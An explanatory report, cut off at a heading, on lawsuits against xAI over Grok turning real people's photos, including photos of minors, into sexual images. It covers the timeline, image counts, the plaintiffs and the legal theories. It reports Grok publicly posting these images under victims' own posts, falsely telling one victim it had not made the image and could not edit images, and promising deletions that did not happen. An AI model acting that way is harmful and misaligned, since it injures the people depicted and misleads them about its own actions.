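# Lawsuits by victims of Grok-generated fake sexual images

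## What did Grok do with people's photos?

Around New Year 2026, users of X, the social network formerly called Twitter, had the AI chatbot Grok turn ordinary photos of real people, most of them women, into sexual images, which Grok's account published on X. Grok answers questions and generates and edits images. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, makes Grok and belongs to the same corporate group as X. Grok runs on its own website and app, and also inside X. Using AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear undressed is called nudification. A sexual image of a real, identifiable person is nonconsensual if somebody makes or shares it without that person's consent.

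Some of the people in these images have sued xAI. The US states of Oregon and Virginia also went to court in November 2026, as Dupré (2026) reported in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. The question in all the cases is whether the company behind an image generator is liable for images its users request.

### How a request worked

A user replied to someone else's photo on X, tagged the bot's account, @grok, and typed a one-line instruction such as "put her in a bikini". Grok generated an altered version of the photo and posted it as a public reply in the same thread. None of this required the consent of the person in the photo.

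Making the fake images took no skill. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected 50,000 posts that asked Grok for images between December 25 and January 1. Its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that plain, direct wording was enough. Of the posts that mentioned @grok, 95% were replies to someone else's post. About 83% of the people making requests appeared to be men.

*Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes what happened to Maddie, a 23-year-old student who had posted a picture of herself and her boyfriend in a bar. One stranger had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and another had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She and her friends reported the images to X, but she received no response, and the images were still up when Bloomberg published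 the story. Other women argued with Grok under its own posts. It often generated an apology and a promise to delete the picture, but in many cases the picture stayed up. A costume performer told Bloomberg that she had tried blocking Grok's account and posting a notice that she did not consent, but neither worked.

On X, Grok automatically published the pictures it made under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers were likely to see them. Tools for making fake nudes existed long before Grok, but most chatbots return a picture to the person who asked for it, who then decides whether to show it to anyone.

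Grok's separate app and website worked more like an ordinary chatbot, and results stayed private unless the user shared them. They also produced more explicit material, including full nudity and sexual acts, according to AI Forensics. Some of the litigation concerns images that never appeared on X.

### From launch to restriction

The most detailed list of dates is in the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the law firm Berger Montague filed against xAI on January 23 for a South Carolina woman. A complaint contains one side's allegations, but most of the dates in this one match other sources to within a few days.

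The firm Berger Montague says that Grok was integrated into X on December 6, 2024, and reached all users. *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, gives the same month for the integration but says that paying subscribers got access first. Both could be right if everyone got the chatbot but only subscribers could use it to make images. Berger Montague says that subscribers could make images from about August 2024.

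On August 4, 2025, xAI added "spicy mode" to Grok Imagine, its image and video generator. The setting produced nude and otherwise sexual pictures. AI Forensics dates it to August 2025 and places it on Grok's website. Berger Montague alleges that the setting undressed women even when nobody asked, and that a reporter who requested images of Taylor Swift without mentioning nudity got topless videos. Grok Imagine is easily confused with the reply bot on X, but xAI restricted them differently.

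Over the following months, more and more X users asked the reply bot to undress people. Berger Montague says X opened image generation to all users for free on December 24, 2025, and KQED also places the change in December. The Independent says a feature for altering real photos launched on December 29, which may be a separate launch or a less exact date for the same one.

In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) traced a surge in Grok's image posts to December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million from December 31 to January 8, about fourteen times as many in the same length of time.

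But the practice began before Musk's post. In the sample that AI Forensics drew mostly from the week before the post, 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing. The main change at New Year seems to have been the volume of such images.

X's first restriction came on January 8 or 9 (the sources differ by a day) and limited image-making by the reply bot to paying users. Grok's account answered everyone else with a notice that the feature was for subscribers and a link to subscribe. Berger Montague, citing researchers, alleges that Grok was still producing 1,500 sexualized fakes an hour on January 9. The law firm calls the preceding two weeks a free trial. That is its own interpretation, but subscribers could still make images as before.

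A second announcement, on January 14 or 15, had two parts, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Grok's X account would no longer alter images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. Separately, Grok would stop users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. Berger Montague's complaint mentions only a location-based limit and alleges that it did nothing to stop the images in the United States.

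The measurements do not support that allegation for the reply bot. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10% by January 13–14. Conger and colleagues reported on January 22 that Grok had largely stopped putting women in bikinis on request, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The allegation has stronger support for the app and the website, which the new limits did not cover and where users could still make sexual images in private.

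xAI's group gave its own account in November 2026, in a statement that Dupré quotes. People who tried to make sexual images of minors with Grok Imagine had, it said, worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and the company had acted promptly to tighten its protections once some of them succeeded. AI Forensics' finding that users had nothing to circumvent looks like a flat contradiction. It concerns the reply bot on X, though, while the company was talking about Grok Imagine and about minors, so both statements could be true. Which product made a given image, and on what date, will therefore matter in each case.

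### How many images

The most often repeated estimate is that Grok generated 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH used an AI tool to sort a random sample of 20,000 images, then scaled the result up to the 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X over 11 days. Three other counts used different samples and definitions.

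| Source of the count | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH, via Engadget | Random sample of 20,000, from December 29 to about January 8 | Realistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similar; images of sexual fluids | 65%, or about 3 million; about 23,000 of children |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Images of women that an AI model classed as sexual | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
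| Genevieve Oh, via The Star | Posts by Grok's account over 24 hours, January 5–6 | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images in CCDH's sample counted as sexualized. With a sample that large, chance would shift CCDH's estimated total by only about 30,000 images in either direction.

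The definition matters far more, because CCDH counted any realistic picture of a person in swimwear, including an ordinary beach scene. CCDH also did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes altered photos of real people with pictures of people who do not exist. The Times counted only women and had staff check a selection of the results by hand, so its figure of 1.8 million is more cautious. Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

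The estimate for children is much less certain. It is based on 101 images in the sample, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The ages were also judged from appearance. The estimate is not a count of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images of minors, including AI-altered images of real children. CCDH's definition included a child in a swimsuit, and whether such a picture is illegal depends on the picture and the law. Some examples were nonetheless serious, such as one in which a user had Grok turn a girl's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. On January 15, 29% of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X.

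The most widely repeated figure in early January came from Oh, an independent researcher of deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people). It is also the hardest to assess, because Bloomberg did not report how she sorted the images. Bloomberg compared her figure of 6,700 images an hour for Grok with an average of 79 an hour on the other five leading sites. The 79 were "undressing" images, but Grok's total also included merely suggestive ones, so the ratio of 85 to 1 is probably too high.

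Her hourly count, however, may be too low. She also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualized. If that share held during the 24 hours she studied, Grok's account posted roughly 190,000 images in that time, while the Times's total averages nearly 490,000 a day. Either January 5–6 was a slow day or her collection missed many of the images.

All four counts leave out what people made privately in the app and on the website. None of them separates out the images at issue in the lawsuits, which show real people who had not consented. A high share of requests were made under other people's posts, which suggests that such images were a large part of the total, but nobody has reliably counted them. The number of victims is also unknown, since one person could be targeted many times. One plaintiff told the court that Grok posted at least six altered images of her in two days.

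### Whom the plaintiffs are suing, and how far the cases have got

The company has changed owners once and names twice since these events. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, xAI acquired the parent of X Corp., the company that runs X, on March 28, 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI's own parent on February 2, 2026. xAI was renamed SpaceXAI on July 6, Gizmodo reported. On October 4, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Its full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. Here, "xAI" refers to the company under all of these names.

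The changes explain why the defendants' names differ between lawsuits. The January 2026 complaint is against X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC, while Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX. xAI, whose chatbot made the images, and X Corp., whose network displayed them, were already under common ownership when the images appeared.

A US civil case begins with a complaint. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because the allegations, even if true, give no right to sue. If the case survives, the two sides exchange evidence, including internal documents and sworn testimony. The case then goes to trial unless the sides settle or the judge decides it on the evidence first. Some of the Grok suits are proposed class actions, which a few people bring on behalf of a larger group. In those cases, the judge must also decide whether the suit may cover the whole group.

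KQED reported that more than five months after the South Carolina woman filed her case, the two sides were still arguing over whether it should move to Texas and whether the court should put it on hold. Three more plaintiffs had joined her by then.

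## What does the victim's lawsuit of November 2026 say?

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, a Muslim writer and activist who founded MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X Corp. on November 18, 2026. She says Grok turned a photo she had posted on X into sexual images and published them underneath it. Her allegations are unproven. The case, *Al-Khatahtbeh v. X.AI Corp.* (5:26-cv-14072), is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) describes the 47-page complaint in detail.

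### What she says happened

The photo was a selfie of the plaintiff in a fur coat and a hijab at Zohran Mamdani's inauguration as mayor of New York, according to Estadão's *Muçulmana processa X por montagens do Grok que removem hijab*, a Brazilian news story that draws on her interview with Wired. Several X accounts replied to the post, asking Grok for sexually explicit images of her. "Grok would respond to these requests by posting the requested images," she says in the complaint.

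She noticed the images on or about January 2, two days after the surge in Grok's image posts began. X restricted the reply bot's image-making to paying users about a week later.

Some of the images showed Al-Khatahtbeh in bikinis and lingerie. In one, Grok had removed her hijab and the outfit she was wearing. Others had a racial slur and a derogatory word written on her forehead. She argues that removing the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and that it targeted her religious identity. A picture of a bare head exposes a woman who covers her hair in public, even if she is otherwise dressed. Most people wouldn't call such a picture sexual, which may be why she links the hijab's removal to the sexualization. Estadão calls this the first suit against xAI over the removal of a hijab.

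She says she reported the images to Grok and to X on about January 2. By her account, X at first only hid them from her, and everyone else could still see them. A victim who checked her own post would then have thought her report had worked. This may have an innocent explanation, since social networks commonly hide a post from the person who reported it while moderators review it. If so, the important facts are how long the moderators took and what they decided.

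Al-Khatahtbeh went to the police around January 3. Around January 12, they advised her to make her X account private, which limits her posts to followers she approves. That could keep strangers from seeing her future photos, but it would not have deleted the fakes, which Grok's account had posted. Two or three days later, X announced its ban on such edits by Grok's account.

By March 20, more of the images had disappeared, at least from her view, but she says some are still public on X. X's records should show when her reports arrived and who could see each image afterwards. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, those records could matter a good deal, because leaving an image up is harder to excuse after the person in it has complained.

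### Who made the images?

Her main argument is that the companies made and posted the images, through xAI's model and the @grok account, and that the users only asked for them. In the words of the complaint, "A user prompt is a request for material; it is not the material itself." She adds that X Corp. built Grok into X as a feature of its own product, which is presumably why she is suing X Corp. as well as xAI.

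The argument is meant to counter a defense that online services often use under a US law known as Section 230. The law generally stops courts from treating a social network as the publisher of a fake nude that somebody else made in a photo editor and uploaded. Al-Khatahtbeh's case is stronger if Grok's pictures are the company's own content, which is for the court to decide.

The obvious reply is that the users did more than ask, since they chose her photo and decided that she should be in lingerie or without her hijab. Nothing in her account suggests that Grok would have made these pictures unprompted. The company has also publicly blamed users, accusing those who misused Grok Imagine of "deliberately violating our Terms of Service" in its statement on the Oregon and Virginia suits (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*).

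Even then, Al-Khatahtbeh can accept that all of those users behaved badly and still argue that the companies made and posted the images.

She also lists precautions that xAI allegedly failed to take, and which she calls standard in the industry:

- keeping sexual content out of the data used to train the model
- red-teaming, which means having testers try to get harmful results out of a system
- filters that check users' requests, and others that check the finished images
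- a process for removing nonconsensual images within 48 hours of a report

Virginia makes a similar comparison in its own suit, arguing that most major AI developers designed their products so that they could not produce sexualized images, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). The comparison helps Al-Khatahtbeh less on the removal of the hijab. Bot Mutiny cites tests by The Guardian in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all removed a hijab from a picture. The picture was AI-generated, so the tests do not show what the chatbots would have done with a photo of a real woman. But they suggest that the industry's usual filters might have blocked the lingerie while allowing the removal of the hijab.

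Al-Khatahtbeh also alleges that X's restriction to paying subscribers left a gap, because users who did not pay could still make sexualized images in the separate Grok app and post them on X themselves. Her own images appeared before the restriction. Who posts an image matters to her main argument, because when a user uploads a picture from the app, the company has made the image but not posted it.

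She cites estimates by CCDH and Oh to show the scale of the problem. These estimates don't prove anything about her own pictures. Because they all came out after January 2, they are weak evidence of what the companies knew when Grok made the first of her pictures, but better evidence of what the companies knew during the weeks the images stayed up.

### The seven claims

A plaintiff can plead several legal routes to the same result, and needs only one of them to succeed. Al-Khatahtbeh has seven. In plain words, she says that the companies:

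1. intentionally distributed sexual images of her without her consent, which section 1708.86 of California's Civil Code allows a victim to sue over;
2. put out a product with a design defect, meaning a flaw in how they designed it;
3. marketed that product in a defective way and failed to warn people of its dangers;
4. were careless in designing, developing and operating Grok;
5. took on a duty to protect people and then carried it out carelessly (lawyers call this negligent undertaking);
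6. caused her emotional distress through carelessness;
7. caused her emotional distress on purpose, or with reckless disregard for the likelihood of it, through outrageous conduct.

The claims differ mainly in what she would have to prove about the companies' state of mind. This is probably hardest to prove for intentional distribution and intentional infliction of distress, because Grok answers requests automatically and she does not allege that any employee picked out her photo. She would have to persuade the court that the companies acted intentionally enough by running a bot that posted such images on request, or through their conduct after her reports.

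For the three negligence claims, she needs to show only that the companies failed to take reasonable care. The defect claims are strict liability claims, so she could win them even if the companies had been careful. But for these claims she has to convince the court that product liability law applies to an AI system that makes pictures.

One of her seven claims is under a California statute that, as she describes it, covers sexually explicit material someone digitally created or substantially altered. A picture of a woman in a bikini may not be explicit enough, and one edited only to remove a headscarf almost certainly is not. The other six claims do not depend on that definition, so they could cover the hijab and the slur even if the statute does not.

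### Why it matters that she had no xAI account

Al-Khatahtbeh says that she has never had an account with Grok or any other xAI product and never agreed to xAI's terms of service. This matters because xAI has already used its terms against another woman who sued.

In January, Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political commentator, sued over sexual images that she says Grok made of her. xAI responded by suing her in Texas for $75,000, the television station KEYT reported. xAI argued that St. Clair had accepted its terms, and that their forum-selection clause required her to bring any dispute with xAI or its affiliates in the courts of Tarrant County, Texas. St. Clair answered that the terms did not apply because she was suing over images made of her without her consent, not over her own use of the platform, according to Fortune (2026).

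Al-Khatahtbeh makes a simpler argument, that she never agreed to xAI's contract. If the court accepts that, xAI will find it much harder to use the contract to move her case to Texas.

Al-Khatahtbeh's position against X Corp. is less secure because she had an X account, and people who open one accept X's terms. X Corp. could therefore argue that those terms bind her, and she would then need an argument like St. Clair's. The terms might also bind her in her dispute with one defendant but not the other. Reports on St. Clair's case differ over whose terms were in dispute, with KEYT referring to xAI's and Fortune to X's.

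### What she is asking for

Al-Khatahtbeh wants the choice of actual damages, which cover the loss she can prove, or statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require her to prove the size of her loss. According to Bot Mutiny, she seeks statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 per violation, or up to $250,000 per violation if the companies acted with malice, as she alleges.

Estadão reports only that she is seeking $250,000. Bot Mutiny's per-violation figures are more likely to be right, because it worked from the complaint itself, and the difference could be large. If a court found ten violations, the range would be $15,000 to $500,000 without malice, and up to $2.5 million with malice. It is not yet clear how many violations she could prove, or whether each image would count as one.

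She also asks for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, and for her lawyers' fees. She wants the companies to give up whatever they gained from their conduct, which may be hard to calculate because X users could get Grok to make images for free at the time.

She also seeks a court order, which is more ambitious than her claim for money. It would require the companies to delete every sexually explicit image of her that they control and stop disclosing such images. They would also have to filter both requests and finished images, and refuse any request to remove clothing from an identifiable real person. When someone reported an image in writing, they would have 72 hours to remove it, a day longer than the period she describes as the industry standard. They would have to certify to the court that they were complying.

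Only the deletion of her own images is specific to her. The filters and refusals would protect anyone whose photo is online, which may be a problem for her because federal courts generally limit an order to what the plaintiff needs. A judge could decide that she needs protection only for pictures of herself and leave other people's pictures to other cases. Her best answer is probably that any stranger can upload a new photo of her, so only a general safeguard would reliably protect her.

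xAI says that it already does some of this. In the statement quoted by Silverman, the company described its protections as "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images of minors or real people." If they work, obeying that part of the order would cost it little. But a company can change its own policy whenever it likes, while a court can punish it for breaking an order. Al-Khatahtbeh's wording is also broader than xAI's. A hijab is clothing, so a ban on removing clothing would arguably cover it, but a ban on explicit images would not.

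### The response so far

xAI had not commented on the case by November 19, Estadão reported. The companies did not have to answer in court by early December either. Under the federal rules, a defendant normally has 21 days from the formal delivery of the complaint, and longer if it agrees to skip that step. Even if Al-Khatahtbeh had delivered hers on the day she filed it, the deadline would have been December 9.

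Her suit appears to be the only one an individual filed over Grok's images in November. Oregon and Virginia sued on November 23 under their consumer protection laws, and New Mexico has since sued Musk himself and his companies, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026).

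## Who else has sued, and how do their cases differ?

Al-Khatahtbeh sued only for herself, over images that she alleges Grok's account posted under her own photo. Other victims have been suing xAI in the United States since January 2026, and many of their cases look different from hers. According to their lawsuits, several of the plaintiffs were children in the photos, and in some cases a relative or acquaintance made the images in private and then traded them online.

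### Pictures posted on X

St. Clair, who is 27 and has a child with Musk, appears to have been the first victim to go to court. She sued xAI in New York on January 15, for herself alone, and xAI has sued her in Texas over its terms of service. She told Fortune that X users were turning pictures from her X profile into sexual ones. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she also says she asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, and that xAI failed to take them down.

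North State Journal's *Mother of Musk’s child sues AI company over sexual deepfake images* (2026) reported that one of the original photos showed her at 14, fully dressed, and that the altered version put her in a bikini. Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the images showed her nude as a teenager. The discrepancy matters because federal law on child sexual abuse material covers sexually explicit pictures, and an ordinary bikini picture probably isn't one. *Elon Musk’s xAI sued again*, a post tracking the litigation on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists twelve claims in her amended complaint of February 3, none of which is a federal child-abuse claim. That fits the bikini version better, though her lawyers may have had other reasons for not including one.

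Eight days after St. Clair sued, the South Carolina woman filed her proposed class action, *Doe v. X.AI Corp.* (5:26-cv-00772), in San José, California. She had posted a fully clothed photo of herself on X on January 2. The next morning she found that Grok's account had posted a version that showed her in a revealing bikini, with nothing on the picture to mark it as fake.

She reported the picture to X several times a day, and X took it down on the third day, after more than a hundred people had seen it. She also complained to Grok. According to Berger Montague, its replies included an apology, but also statements that it had not made the picture and could not generate or edit images at all. If her account is right, those statements were false, and a victim who believed them might have stopped looking for the source.

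She lost about five hours of unpaid work. A loss that small would rarely justify a lawsuit against a large company, which is one of Berger Montague's reasons for asking the court to let her sue on behalf of a group.

Two of her three co-plaintiffs also use X, KQED reported. One, a woman from Ohio, put a photo on X on January 1 and says Grok posted several altered versions. The other, a man from New Jersey, posted a shirtless photo of himself on January 4 and found two altered versions the next day. Some coverage, including Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*, overlooks him and describes the plaintiffs as women. The proposed group can also include men, since its definition covers "all persons".

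The fourth plaintiff, identified in court papers as South Carolina Roe, has a very different case. She isn't alleged to be an X user. On February 26 she learned that her father had been arrested on charges of possessing and distributing child sexual abuse material. She says he used Grok to turn pictures of her as a minor into sexual images, and that nobody shared them on X.

Her claim fits poorly with the group that Berger Montague originally proposed, which was everyone in the United States shown in "sexualized or revealing deepfakes" that Grok had both created and disseminated. Giving a picture to the man who asked for it might count as dissemination, but it is very different from posting it publicly. The lawyers may have addressed this in their amended complaint, which MLex's *X.AI faces amended US claims over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reported on May 1. If they have not, xAI can argue that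 her claim is not typical of the group's, which is one factor a judge considers before allowing a class action.

### The Tennessee teenagers and the unnamed app

On March 16, three teenagers from Tennessee filed a separate proposed class action in the same court, *Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp.* (5:26-cv-02246). Their images did not come from Grok's account on X. On December 6, 2025, weeks before the surge there, a stranger messaged one of the girls on Instagram to tell her that somebody she knew had put sexual pictures of her on Discord, a chat platform.

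According to the teenagers' complaint, the stranger then sent her files that included several nude images and a video in which she appeared to undress. She recognized the photos used to make them. One was from her school's homecoming celebration in September 2025, another was her yearbook picture, and the video used her image from a photo with her family. The man who allegedly made the files had befriended her and got her to send him photos of herself.

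His Discord server held images of at least 18 other girls, many from her school, apparently along with the victims' first names and the school's name. Police arrested him in late December. According to the complaint, an investigator said he had also traded the first girl's files in Telegram group chats for sexual material showing other children. The other two plaintiffs learned about their images from the police on February 12. One of those images was made from a photo of a girl on a beach, which the lawyers think came from her Instagram account.

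The teenagers' images are now in a database run by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit that receives US reports of child sexual abuse material. NCMEC will notify the teenagers whenever the files turn up in a criminal case, probably for the rest of their lives.

The link to xAI is less direct than in the X cases. The man did not use the Grok chatbot, according to Michigan Public. Police told one girl's mother that he had used xAI's technology through another company's app on his phone. The complaint does not name the app, but the lawyers believe its maker paid xAI for access to Grok's image model. They argue that xAI's own servers must have made and sent out every picture, because xAI had not released that model for others to run.

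But an amended complaint in July made it less clear which company's model was involved. It added Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, as a defendant. It also alleges that the app "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). In March, the teenagers' lawyers had said almost the same thing about Grok. Both statements could be true, since an app can offer more than one model. Or the lawyers may not yet know which model made which file, and may want both companies in the case until they find out.

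This could be hard to prove. If the app did send its requests to xAI, the company's servers may have kept records of them. Stability AI's models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on other computers, where the company generally can't see how they are used. The plaintiffs accuse Stability AI of weakening its safeguards after users complained. The company told NPR that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest that safety is not one of its top priorities.

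### Two plaintiffs whose images came straight from Grok

The July amendment also added two plaintiffs, Jane Doe 4 from Wyoming and Jane Doe 5 from Wisconsin. Both say that men they or their families knew used Grok itself. The dispute over the app therefore doesn't apply to them, which probably makes them the stronger plaintiffs against xAI.

Jane Doe 4 alleges that her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photo of her asleep at age 11. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes the complaint as saying that he chose Grok because it was "less restrictive than other AI models". He traded the results online and killed himself two days after the authorities charged him.

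Jane Doe 4 is almost certainly in her 20s now, as Michigan Public says in describing the complaint. SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs* (2026) calls her a minor, but it is a short summary of a CyberScoop article that gives only her age in the photo. Her lawyers also quote her directly in their announcement, while Jane Doe 5's mother speaks for her daughter. Jane Doe 4 doesn't need to be a minor today to use the federal child-abuse laws, which also protect adults when somebody alters a picture of them as children.

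Her case also alleges that xAI delayed the investigation of her stepfather. In February 2026, after he asked Grok for an image of her being raped, xAI sent a report to NCMEC, as the law requires. According to the law firm Lieff Cabraser, which represents the plaintiffs, the report included the original photo but omitted the generated images and his IP address, which would have helped to locate him. Lieff Cabraser says that xAI ignored repeated requests for the address and held up the investigation for weeks. The firm also says NCMEC judged 90% of xAI's reports to be of no practical use to the police because they lacked user information.

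The report to NCMEC helps xAI by showing that the company had some way of catching such requests, but it also suggests that the company knew about this user by February. If he had already made thousands of images by then, a jury may wonder why the system caught only one request. xAI's reports lack detail, but NCMEC wrote in March that many online services leave out useful details because the law doesn't require them.

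Jane Doe 5 was 14 in the photo at issue, taken at her eighth-grade graduation. She says an adult relative of a classmate used Grok to turn it into abuse material, which he shared with others. Police arrested and charged him, but much of the material is still online, according to CyberScoop.

In March, the lawyers wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood pictures Grok had altered into identifiable sexual images. Lieff Cabraser says they now propose two national groups, one for people with claims against xAI and one for people with claims against Stability AI, each with a smaller group for Tennessee.

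### The Arkansas families

Families in Arkansas have filed their own suits instead of joining a class action. The first concerns a Bentonville photographer who allegedly used Grok to turn pictures of a 10-year-old client and other children into sexual images. Police arrested him on June 10 and reportedly found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on his phone, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1619* (2026). OECD's *Photographer Charged for Using Grok AI to Generate Child Abuse Material* (2026) reports that he faces more than 200 charges.

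Potts Law Firm (2026), which represents the family, announced that suit on July 23. By August 14 the firm had filed four. The fourth is on behalf of a 16-year-old boy, the firm's first male client in these cases, and the firm does not say who made the images of him. The first and fourth suits name X Corp. as well as xAI.

Keeping a child's photos off social media would not have helped here, since the photographer already had the pictures. Jane Doe 4's stepfather presumably didn't need social media to get a photo of her either.

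xAI has sued the photographer for violating its terms of service. He appears to be one of two users whom the company sued in late August, asking them to pay the costs of the victims' lawsuits, according to Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. Even if xAI wins, a man facing hundreds of criminal charges may not be able to pay much.

### A survivor whose pictures were already abuse material

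The cases above involve innocent photos that somebody made sexual, but a proposed class action filed in San José on August 26 involves images that were criminal from the start. The plaintiff, Jane Doe 1 (not the Tennessee girl with the same pseudonym), was of preschool age when a man began abusing her and recording it. The recordings have circulated for about 20 years, and she says Grok used them to generate new abuse images of her.

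It is usually hard to show that an AI-made picture depicts a particular child, but her lawyers say they can because police and child protection groups keep a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each known abuse image. Her lawyers told The Guardian, in a report carried by the Irish Examiner, that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection used those fingerprints to identify AI-generated images of her on X.

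The complaint offers two explanations of how her pictures got into Grok, and they need different evidence. One is that Grok altered real photos of her into new images. The other is that xAI trained the model on abuse images, including hers. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that her lawyers note xAI's terms treat posts on X as training material, and infer that Grok has probably taken in any abuse images posted there over the past year. Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026) reports that they also allege xAI fed Grok's abusive output back into its training, potentially creating a cycle.

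The fingerprints seem to support the first explanation better than the second. Some hashes match only exact copies of a file, while others still match after small changes. A match would therefore suggest that the new picture was close to an old one, perhaps because somebody gave Grok the old picture to edit. A picture that Grok generated from scratch would be much less likely to match, even if the model had trained on her images. She will probably need xAI's records of its training data to prove the training claim.

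The plaintiff's lawyers hope to represent thousands of victims. CyberScoop's article says that thousands are suing, but other reports mention only one plaintiff. She wants money and an order to destroy any illegal material that xAI holds, according to AFP's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images* (2026).

She and South Carolina Roe may also belong to the group in the Tennessee teenagers' case, because its original definition covered anyone whose real childhood pictures Grok had made into sexual images. Courts normally avoid compensating one person twice for the same injury, so the judges may have to coordinate the cases or redefine the groups.

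None of these suits is known to have been dismissed or settled, although a settlement could be confidential. Law360 reported that the January class action is going ahead in California after the judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas. St. Clair's case was being transferred to Texas in July, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

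### Why the differences matter

The table sorts the plaintiffs by whether they had an X account. "Unclear" in the last column means that neither the complaints nor the news coverage establishes this.

| Plaintiff | In the original photo | How the sexual image was made | How others saw it | X user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Khatahtbeh | Adult | Grok on X | Grok's account posted it | Yes |
| St. Clair | Adult, and 14 in at least one photo | Grok on X | On X | Yes |
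| South Carolina, Ohio and New Jersey plaintiffs | Adults | Grok on X | Grok's account posted it | Yes |
| South Carolina Roe | Minor | Grok, privately | Not on X | Not alleged |
| Three Tennessee teenagers | Minors | Another company's app, using Grok, Stable Diffusion or both | The user traded it on Discord, Telegram or the file-sharing site Mega | Unclear |
| Jane Does 4 and 5 | Minors | Grok, privately | The user traded or shared it online | Unclear |
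| Arkansas children | Minors | Grok; a photographer used it in the first case | The photographer allegedly spread it in the first case | Unclear |
| August plaintiff | Small child | Grok, from existing abuse images | On X | Unclear |

Age affects which laws a plaintiff can use and how much money is at stake. The August plaintiff is suing under a federal law that lets victims of child sexual abuse material recover at least $150,000 per violation, AFP says. The Tennessee case relies on the same law. Adults in bikini pictures have to use state laws and general claims such as negligence, and may have to prove how badly the pictures hurt them. But the federal provisions that the teenagers cite require the company to have acted knowingly, and xAI can argue that no employee ever saw the pictures.

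It also matters who showed the image to other people. When Grok's account posted the image, the plaintiff can use Al-Khatahtbeh's argument that the companies published it. In the private cases, xAI can say it gave the image to one user, who then committed a crime by trading it. The Tennessee lawyers reply that sending an abuse image from xAI's servers to a customer is already distribution. Even if a court accepts that, the parties could still argue over how much of the later harm xAI is responsible for.

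When a picture was made with another company's app, the plaintiffs have to prove that Grok generated it, and xAI can point to the app's maker as the business that dealt with the user. But if xAI sold that company access to Grok, the plaintiffs can argue that xAI profited from the images and could have blocked them on its own servers.

As in Al-Khatahtbeh's case, having an X account matters because of the terms of service. xAI says the three X users in the January case also agreed to sue in Texas. That argument is much harder to make against South Carolina Roe or a child whose photographer used Grok.

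Jane Doe 4's stepfather was still using Grok in February, weeks after X banned its reply bot from making such edits. The AI Incident Database, citing the first Arkansas complaint, dates the incident in that case to April 22. If these dates are right, xAI can't easily defend the private cases by saying that a new feature took it by surprise at New Year, because by February it had already faced a public scandal and several lawsuits over the same kind of image.

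## Is Grok's output the company's content or the user's?

Section 230 could end many of these lawsuits before anyone at xAI has to testify. Whether it protects xAI depends on whose content a Grok image is. When the scandal broke in January, Swift (2026) wrote in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that US courts had yet to decide whether a generative AI model creates content or only hosts it. No court is known to have decided this in a Grok image case since then.

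### What the law protects

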